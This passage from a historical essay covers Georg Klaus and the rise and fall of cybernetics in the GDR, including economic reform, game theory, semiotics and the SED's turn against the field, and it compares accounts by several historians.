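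Baker also traces one feature of the reform to the cybernetic idea of the black box, a device that an observer judges only by what goes in and what comes out. The association in charge of a branch of industry would look at the materials a factory received and the goods it delivered, and leave the work in between to the factory. In 1964 Ulbricht described the aim as "a certain self-regulation" on the basis of the plan. Thiel later said that Klaus wanted to make the economy more flexible, with Marx.

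Franz objects that economic control loops need a working market. The reformers calculated industrial prices from production costs and a planned rate of profit. If a pair of shoes costs 20 marks to make and the planned profit is 10 per cent, the price is 22 marks, however many pairs sell. In a market, unsold shoes would bring the price down, and the factory would have a reason to make fewer. The planned price doesn't respond to sales, so the feedback loop that the reform needed stays open. Managers, as Franz puts it, had to behave as if there were a market.

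Klaus blamed the way officials applied the reform, with half measures and constant returns to command from above. He may well have been right, but that doesn't remove the difficulty with prices. There were also few signs of cybernetics in the factories, and Segal concludes that plant managers were never in a position to apply it.

### How often a manager needs reports

The most concrete advice Klaus gave to managers appeared in *Einheit* in 1965, in an article he wrote with Gerda Schnauss against bureaucracy. They took up Shannon's sampling theorem, which telephone engineers use to decide how often they must measure a signal in order to reconstruct it. If *B* is the highest frequency in the signal, the time between measurements must satisfy

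Δ*t* < 1 / (2*B*)

Klaus and Schnauss advised the head of an industrial association to find out first how fast the relevant quantities fluctuate, since this would determine how often to check them and give orders. Checking too rarely would harm quality, and checking too often would create unnecessary paperwork.

Suppose that a factory's stock of steel averages 100 tonnes and swings 20 tonnes either way, in a regular wave that repeats every ten days. Then *B* is 0.1 cycles a day, and the reports must be less than 1/0.2 = 5 days apart. If the first report comes on a day when the stock is at its average and rising, the manager sees these figures:

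| Days between reports | Stock reported, in tonnes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 8 | 100, 81, 88, 112, 119, 100 |
| 5 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| 4 | 100, 112, 81, 119, 88, 100 |

With a report every ten days, or even every five, the stock seems perfectly steady. Reports every eight days are worse, because they show a slow forty-day wave that does not exist. A manager who ordered steel to counter it would add to the disorder. Reports every four days look ragged, but only one wave with a period of ten days or more will fit a long enough series.

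The advice is sound within limits, and reporting every eight days can indeed mislead. But the theorem holds only for signals with a highest frequency. Sudden events such as a burst boiler or a missing train have no such limit, and no reporting schedule fixed in advance will catch them promptly. The rule also depends on honest figures, and managers whose bonuses depended on the plan had reasons to make theirs look better. Segal cites the article as an example of the near-euphoria among cyberneticists at the time.

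### The missing chips

Baker describes Klaus as a firm advocate of a microelectronics industry. He writes that, largely because of Klaus's influence, the GDR at its collapse had the only significant microelectronics industry in Eastern Europe outside the Soviet Union. His source is an article by Benjamin Robinson.

Franz's account of the 1960s makes the claim hard to believe. Drawing on the historian Dolores Augustine, he writes that the Academy of Sciences, where Klaus worked, ignored microelectronics throughout the reform period. Scientists and politicians regarded integrated circuits, which combine many electronic parts on one chip, as an expensive oddity for spacecraft. Rompe, who had spoken against cybernetics in the Academy, saw no need to give integrated circuits more support and recommended improving the older transistor technology. The physicist Werner Hartmann urged the opposite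 in a 1960 memorandum. Apel got him an institute, but he received little money and had hardly any contact with industry.

Ordinary computers were scarce too. Baker himself reports that economic planners in the port of Rostock had only one computer, and that the shortage lasted until the end of the GDR. The timing also counts against Baker's argument. The SED decided on its major microelectronics programme in 1977, three years after Klaus died and several years after cybernetics had fallen from favour. Klaus may have argued for computers and helped to make them respectable, but he was not responsible for the industry of the 1980s.

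### Reputation and protection

By the middle of the decade Klaus was among the leading philosophers of the GDR, and confident enough to tell his colleagues how to work. In 1964 the physicist Max Steenbeck challenged the philosophers to a debate, and Klaus answered with an article on whether philosophy and philosophers were necessary. He wrote that the Marxist classics were not Church Fathers. They did not cover mathematical logic, quantum physics or cybernetics, so Marxists had to start something new in those fields and stop hunting for quotations. Klaus's own 1961 book had relied heavily on quotations from Lenin, but by 1964 Ulbricht had endorsed cybernetics and Klaus needed them less.

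Klaus reached a wide public through reference works and introductions. He edited a dictionary of philosophy with Manfred Buhr. *Philosophisches Wörterbuch* had reached an eleventh edition the year after his death (Klaus and Buhr 1975). His dictionary of cybernetics came out in 1967, according to Franz; Baker dates it to 1969, probably from a later edition. Klaus hoped it would help to end the separation of the natural sciences, engineering and the humanities. *Was ist, was soll Kybernetik?* ("What Is Cybernetics, and What Is It For?", 1966), written with his pupil Heinz Liebscher, went through nine editions of 100,000 copies each, by Segal's count. Thiel, who credits Liebscher with the manuscript, thinks that Klaus's books left few lasting traces despite these print runs, because many readers wanted praise from those in authority more than knowledge.

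The state awarded Klaus two National Prizes and the Order of Karl Marx, one of its highest decorations. Thiel mentions all three and Segal the two prizes, but neither gives the years. The dates would matter because Segal says the journals did not print Klaus's critics on account of his standing as a prizewinner and a survivor of the camps. Together with Hager's order to leave him in peace, this standing protected Klaus from the dogmatists. It also spared him a public argument with Fuchs-Kittowski, who wanted less dogmatism.

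The chemist Robert Havemann had no such protection. He too had resisted the Nazis, and he took part in the *Einheit* meeting of 1961. But he later criticised the party's dogmatism in public lectures, and the SED expelled him in 1964 and afterwards put him under house arrest. Baker writes, without giving a date, that Klaus attacked him in the party press as a revisionist. That same year East German defectors described Klaus as "a new and more effective Havemann", according to *The Prussian Heresy* (1970), a CIA intelligence report that Baker quotes. Klaus was indeed influential, since the men reforming the economy listened to him. But he kept that influence by staying loyal to the party in public, which here included attacking Havemann for his dissent. Baker adds that the party never reprimanded Klaus, which overlooks the rebuke at Jena in 1952.

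By 1962 Klaus was gravely ill and often worked from his bed. Even in these years his protection was limited. Thiel writes that hostility to Klaus led to the suspension of all research in his field except what he did himself or entrusted to two approved assistants, although he had enough ideas for several institutes. No state plan ever provided for work on mathematics and dialectics together. Lucky circumstances allowed some of it until 1966, but after that the authorities rejected every application.

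## Signs, games and the loss of political support, 1968–1974

The authorities had stopped new research in Klaus's field, but he could still publish, and his *Spieltheorie in philosophischer Sicht* ("Game Theory in Philosophical Perspective") came out in 1968. Bibliographies list him as its only author, but Thiel treats it as a book by Klaus and Heinz Liebscher, and writes that Liebscher produced the manuscript.

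### Games as models

Klaus defined games very broadly. In a passage quoted by Franz, he describes them in their original form as operations on material or mental models of reality. People play either to learn a form of combat or to work through a situation that may arise later. A general who moves counters across a map is rehearsing a possible battle. The idea grew out of the concept of the internal model, because a system that can test actions on a model of its surroundings can also use that model for play.

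Klaus also defended play that has no purpose outside itself. People who invent symbols and rules for fun build up a stock of them, and some may prove useful when circumstances change. Sixteenth-century mathematicians distrusted imaginary numbers, for example, but electrical engineers now use them every day. Klaus adapted a line spoken by Goethe's Mephistopheles, calling the player part of a force that wants the useless and ends up creating the useful.

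He placed this player, *homo ludens*, between *homo sapiens*, the thinker, and *homo faber*, the maker. The player tries out the thinker's ideas on a model, where failure does little harm, and the maker can then build what works. Franz describes the three and their surroundings as a chain of feedback.

Klaus even applied the idea to communism, writing that one could construct several models of the future communist society and that nothing real corresponded to them. The remark was awkward in a state whose ruling party claimed to know the laws of history, because it implied that somebody had to choose among the models without an original to compare them with.

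Game theory proper begins with strategic games of the zero-sum kind, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose that two players choose in secret and the second then pays the first the number of marks shown here:

| | Second player: left | Second player: right |
|---|---|---|
| First player: top | 2 | 3 |
| First player: bottom | 1 | 4 |

The first player is sure of at least 2 marks by choosing top, but of only 1 by choosing bottom. The second never pays more than 2 by choosing left, but might pay 4 by choosing right. If both play safe, the payment is 2, and neither can improve on it by switching alone. Mathematicians call such a result a saddle point:

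largest row minimum = smallest column maximum = 2

Many games have no saddle point. In one such game, each player lays down a coin, and the first player wins a mark if the coins match and loses one if they differ. A player who guesses the other's choice can always win. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that players in such games do best to choose at random with the right probabilities, which in this game means playing heads half the time. The first player's average gain is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, whatever the second does.

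According to Thiel, the book offered games like these as a second mathematical model of dialectical contradiction, alongside feedback. Klaus also thought that strategic games, unlike dice games or strictly determined ones, left room for human freedom. "That is their magic, their limit and their danger," he wrote. Thiel concludes more soberly that players have no freedom in a game with a saddle point, and that a single round of a game without one is undetermined rather than free.

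Thiel is right about perfect players. Chess, Klaus's own game, has a saddle point in theory, so perfect players would always get the same result. But the freedom that Klaus found in strategic games depends on the players' ignorance. Nobody knows the perfect moves, so real players still have to weigh their options and choose.

Segal reports that dogmatic philosophers also reproached Klaus for citing "enemies of the proletarian class", namely von Neumann, the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the chess champion Emanuel Lasker. Von Neumann had worked on the American atomic bomb, and he and Morgenstern had written the founding book of game theory in 1944. The label fits Lasker badly, since he was a German Jew who left Germany when Hitler came to power and lived for a time in Moscow. A theorem's truth does not depend on anyone's politics, but Klaus could not easily say so, because he had defended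 cybernetics by conceding that science serves the ruling class.

### Democracy as regulation

The party had a more serious reason to worry about his cybernetics. In *Kybernetik und Erkenntnistheorie* ("Cybernetics and the Theory of Knowledge", 1966), Klaus wrote that complete democracy would be a system of regulation throughout, whereas total centralism would be perfect steering. He noted that total steering inevitably raises the problem of freedom and human dignity, but he set that problem aside and asked only whether such a system could work.

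A ministry that allots the winter's coal in September would have to foresee every cold spell, mine accident and broken locomotive. It needs much less foresight if towns report shortages and it can redirect the trains. Klaus's question was shrewd because it let a loyal party member argue for democracy on grounds of efficiency alone.

Klaus started from democratic centralism, the communist rule that lower bodies elect and advise higher ones, whose decisions then bind everyone. He did not propose competing parties. In practice the SED relied on the binding decisions, while Klaus took the advice from below seriously. In *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* he wrote that the people who carry out decisions should influence the leadership through feedback, and should help to shape planning and forecasting as well as work towards the system's goals.

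Klaus kept the hierarchy but wanted its parts to be free to make some decisions within a framework set from above. He called such hierarchies multistable, a term from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In a multistable system, one part can deal with a disturbance while the others carry on. For example, if a town's bakery oven breaks down, the town can get bread from neighbouring towns without asking a minister.

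Klaus illustrated political leadership with an image from the Greek writer Plutarch. A helmsman has the rudder outside himself and a captain above him, but a politician must have both within himself, and his rudder is speech. The image suited Klaus's subject, since "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for helmsman. Franz adds that a speaker can watch the listeners and adjust the speech, or even its goal.

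The effect of citizens' feedback on the party's power depends largely on whether it can change the goal. A thermostat, for example, does not choose its 20 degrees. If citizens report only on how well a plan is working, the party still sets the target, and their feedback makes its rule more efficient. But the party no longer leads in the way it claimed to if citizens help to choose the target. Klaus's remarks on planning and forecasting seem to favour giving them a share in that choice. Segal writes that Klaus also treated the party as a learning system and implicitly questioned its leading role. A learning system corrects its mistakes, so this view conflicted with the refrain of a well-known SED song that the party is always right.

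Lawyers argued over the same issue. *Sozialistische Verfassung DDR Kommentar* (1982), a commentary on the GDR constitution, describes an editorial conference of the journal *Staat und Recht* in September 1968. Participants sharply criticised the view that legal theory is a theory of how political systems regulate themselves, with targets that they themselves produce.

Haufe (1980), in *Dialektik und Kybernetik in der DDR*, argues that the party was also uneasy because adopting cybernetic ideas exposed the existing order to a tangible test of success. A party that rules in the name of history can ask people to wait for results, but a regulator is judged by whether it works.

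In a 1970 report quoted by Baker, the CIA found in "cybernetic revisionism" a critique of bureaucracy and a wish to let popular economic desires act as a check on the elite, but also an acceptance of central control and of a larger elite that included technical experts. This is a reason not to see Klaus as a liberal democrat, since he wanted the leadership to listen but still expected it to lead.

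The economy posed the same problem, and the events of 1968 support both Klaus's complaint about half-hearted reform and Franz's objection about the missing market. That year the leadership selected parts of chemistry, engineering and electronics for central promotion, and resources went to these key technologies while the rest of the economy stagnated. This was the return to command that Klaus complained of, but without market prices the planners also had little basis for judging where money would do most good. Franz cites the historian André Steiner, who argued that under state ownership only highly competent democratic bodies could have made such choices. The GDR had none, so the economic reform depended on a political reform that the party refused.

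The conflict also affected the size of computers. In 1959 the Dresden mathematician N. Joachim Lehmann developed a computer that one person could use at a desk. Franz quotes Lehmann's recollection that large computing centres suited the central steering of society, while small machines would have spread computing power almost beyond control.

### Words and propaganda

Feedback from citizens consists largely of words, and Klaus had been working on a theory of signs since the early 1960s. He set it out in *Semiotik und Erkenntnistheorie* ("Semiotics and the Theory of Knowledge", 1963) and *Die Macht des Wortes* ("The Power of the Word", 1964). He drew on the American philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce, whom he called the modern ancestor of semiotics, and Charles Morris, who had divided the subject into syntax, semantics and pragmatics. Klaus added a fourth branch, sigmatics.

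The German word *Mauer* ("wall"), which is not Klaus's own example, can illustrate all four:

| Branch | Relation it studies | The word *Mauer* |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Sign to other signs | A feminine noun with the plural *Mauern* |
| Semantics | Sign to meaning | A solid upright structure that encloses or divides |
| Sigmatics | Sign to object | The actual barrier through Berlin |
| Pragmatics | Sign to its users | An accusation when Western politicians used it |

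East German officials called the same barrier the "antifascist protection rampart". Both expressions refer to the same object, so they agree sigmatically, but they differ in meaning and in their effect on listeners.

Klaus's model came from the Stoics, who distinguished the sound of a word, its meaning, and the object that exists independently of it. Franz notes that scholars still dispute whether sigmatics, the study of the relation between signs and objects, deserves to be a separate branch. Morris had already put that relation under semantics. There is a good case for leaving it there, since somebody who does not know what *Mauer* means cannot pick out a wall. In Klaus's favour, a word can have a meaning but no object. Readers in the GDR understood the words "communist society", for example, but Klaus himself wrote that nothing real yet corresponded to models of it.

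Two former pupils, Dieter Wittich and Alfred Kosing, criticised Klaus for counting semiotics as part of the theory of knowledge. He denied equating the two fields, but argued that people can gain knowledge only by forming and interpreting signs.

Klaus took a further distinction from the logician Joseph Bocheński. A sign has eidetic sense if it stands for some content, and operative sense if there are rules for handling it. A child adding 27 and 35 writes down 2 and carries 1, whether the numbers refer to apples or tanks. Computers work entirely with operative signs. In 1967 the musicologist Günter Mayer used the distinction to defend modern music against East German traditionalists, arguing that if operative signs were full signs, music did not need a message to be meaningful.

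The theory was most politically sensitive where it dealt with propaganda. The party expected scholars and journalists to show partisanship (*Parteilichkeit*), meaning commitment to the working class, and held that this supported truth. Franz credits Klaus with separating the two. Under his four branches, the truth of a statement depends on its meaning and the objects it refers to, while partisanship belongs to pragmatics because it concerns whom the statement serves. For example, the sentence "The factory has fulfilled its plan" may encourage the workers even if it is false.

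*Sprache der Politik* ("The Language of Politics", 1971) applied this work to political language. Franz writes that Klaus questioned the GDR's usual agitation and propaganda, and Klaus's own concepts suggest two faults in it. By Shannon's measure, a slogan that readers can complete after two words carries almost no information. Propaganda was also verbal steering, because no reply could change the messages the party sent out. Franz contrasts this with Plutarch's politician, who gives reasons and puts plans up for discussion, both of which the GDR's highest bodies avoided.

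### The turn against cybernetics

Cybernetics was at its public height in April 1967, when Ulbricht told the party congress that the SED would work at the new science until it had mastered it completely. In the first volume of the congress minutes (SED, 1967), a speaker predicts that cybernetics will become considerably more important for planning and leading society. The second volume (SED, 1967) contains praise for the *Wörterbuch der Kybernetik*, the dictionary that Klaus had edited. The playwright Heiner Müller, quoted in *Programmer un pays* (Segal, 2009), remembered cybernetics as a substitute religion for party officials.

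This enthusiasm had few practical results. The congress elected Klaus-Dieter Wüstneck, a philosopher from a technical college, as a candidate member of the Central Committee so that he could promote cybernetics. He told Segal he had learned of this role only just before the vote. He then led a ministry commission on the teaching of cybernetics, but the ministry never carried out the commission's proposals. Hundreds of young people who had trained in cybernetics in the Soviet Union came home with no prospect of using what they had learned.

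The trouble had begun earlier. In 1966 the Politburo asked Liebscher to study how the party could reorganise its internal information system. Hager, Honecker and Mittag formally reprimanded him for the study because they disliked its cybernetic concept of information. The first refusals of research applications that Thiel reports also came before the Prague Spring, the attempt by Czechoslovak communists to liberalise their state. Soviet and allied troops ended that attempt in August 1968. According to Haufe, the official line on cybernetics became critical and distant after these events.

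In April 1969 the Central Committee sharply criticised an article in the journal *Spektrum* by Klaus's collaborator Liebscher, and on 30 April Hager attacked Liebscher by name in *Neues Deutschland*. The editor of *Spektrum* lost his post at once. Segal thinks the Central Committee panicked mainly over a possible challenge to the party's leading role. Hager had protected Klaus before, and this time too he named Liebscher rather than Klaus.

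Klaus defended cybernetics in *Einheit* in September 1970. He wrote that one could draw Marx's account of value and price as a control diagram. He asked whether cybernetics had therefore replaced Marx's theory, and answered, "Of course not!" The diagram made the relation easier to see, but the theory behind it came from political economy. The distinction is sound, but *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* contained a diagram of the whole of society as a control system, which made his assurances harder to believe. Baker writes that the party, which had accepted a "Marxist Cybernetics", now feared a "Cybernetic Marxism".

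In May 1971 Honecker replaced Ulbricht as head of the SED. He presented his economic programme to the party congress that June (Honecker 1971, *Erich Honecker on the “Unity of Economic and Social Policy”*). The programme still encouraged new technology but gave priority to consumer goods, in the hope that better living standards would secure political loyalty. Harry Tisch, the party secretary in Rostock, told the congress that the whole people would understand Honecker's language. *Sozialistische Verfassung DDR Kommentar* presents the remark as a criticism of the excessive talk of "social systems" in the years before.

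Segal quotes Honecker as giving a much harsher verdict at the congress, that cybernetics and systems research had at last been shown to be pseudosciences. For this, the only source he cites in both of his accounts is a milder article that Hager published in *Einheit* that November. Hager wrote that cybernetics and systems theory "are and remain" important, but must not replace Marxist philosophy or supply the party's political language. If they did, he warned, the party would cease to be Marxist-Leninist.

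If Honecker had publicly declared the subject a pseudoscience, Hager would probably not have called it important five months later. In his report in the congress minutes, SED (1971), Honecker calls for closer ties between science and production, which fits Hager's position better than the quotation does. Unless the quotation can be traced to a page in the minutes, Hager's article is the safer guide to party policy.

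Klaus made concessions but kept publishing. A third edition of *Kybernetik und Gesellschaft* appeared with a preface that Segal calls almost a self-criticism, the admission of error that communist parties expected from members in trouble. Segal dates the edition to 1973. Franz dates the revision to 1972 in his text and the book to 1973 in his notes, so Klaus probably finished it in 1972 and it appeared the next year. The book still called for participation from below, so the preface may have been a condition for publishing the rest.

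Also in 1973 he published *Kybernetik – eine neue Universalphilosophie der Gesellschaft?* ("Cybernetics: A New Universal Philosophy of Society?") in a series criticising bourgeois ideology. The title suggests that cybernetics was not such a philosophy, which was Hager's position and had been Klaus's own in 1960.

Franz writes that cybernetics became the scapegoat for the failed economic reform. Segal considers this blame unjust and notes that discussion moved on to microelectronics and computer science in the early 1970s. Cybernetics survived longest in economics, where the last conference on it took place in 1985.

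### Illness and death

By then Klaus had been gravely ill for about a decade. Baker traces the illness to his captivity in Belgium in 1945, and according to Franz it was ultimately untreatable. Klaus spent his last years in bed and dictated his final works into a machine when he could no longer write by hand.

Klaus died on 29 July 1974, aged 61. That year *Was ist, was soll Kybernetik?*, his popular introduction with Liebscher, reached its ninth edition. In his later article, Segal seems to give 100,000 copies as the total for all nine editions, a more plausible figure than his earlier count.
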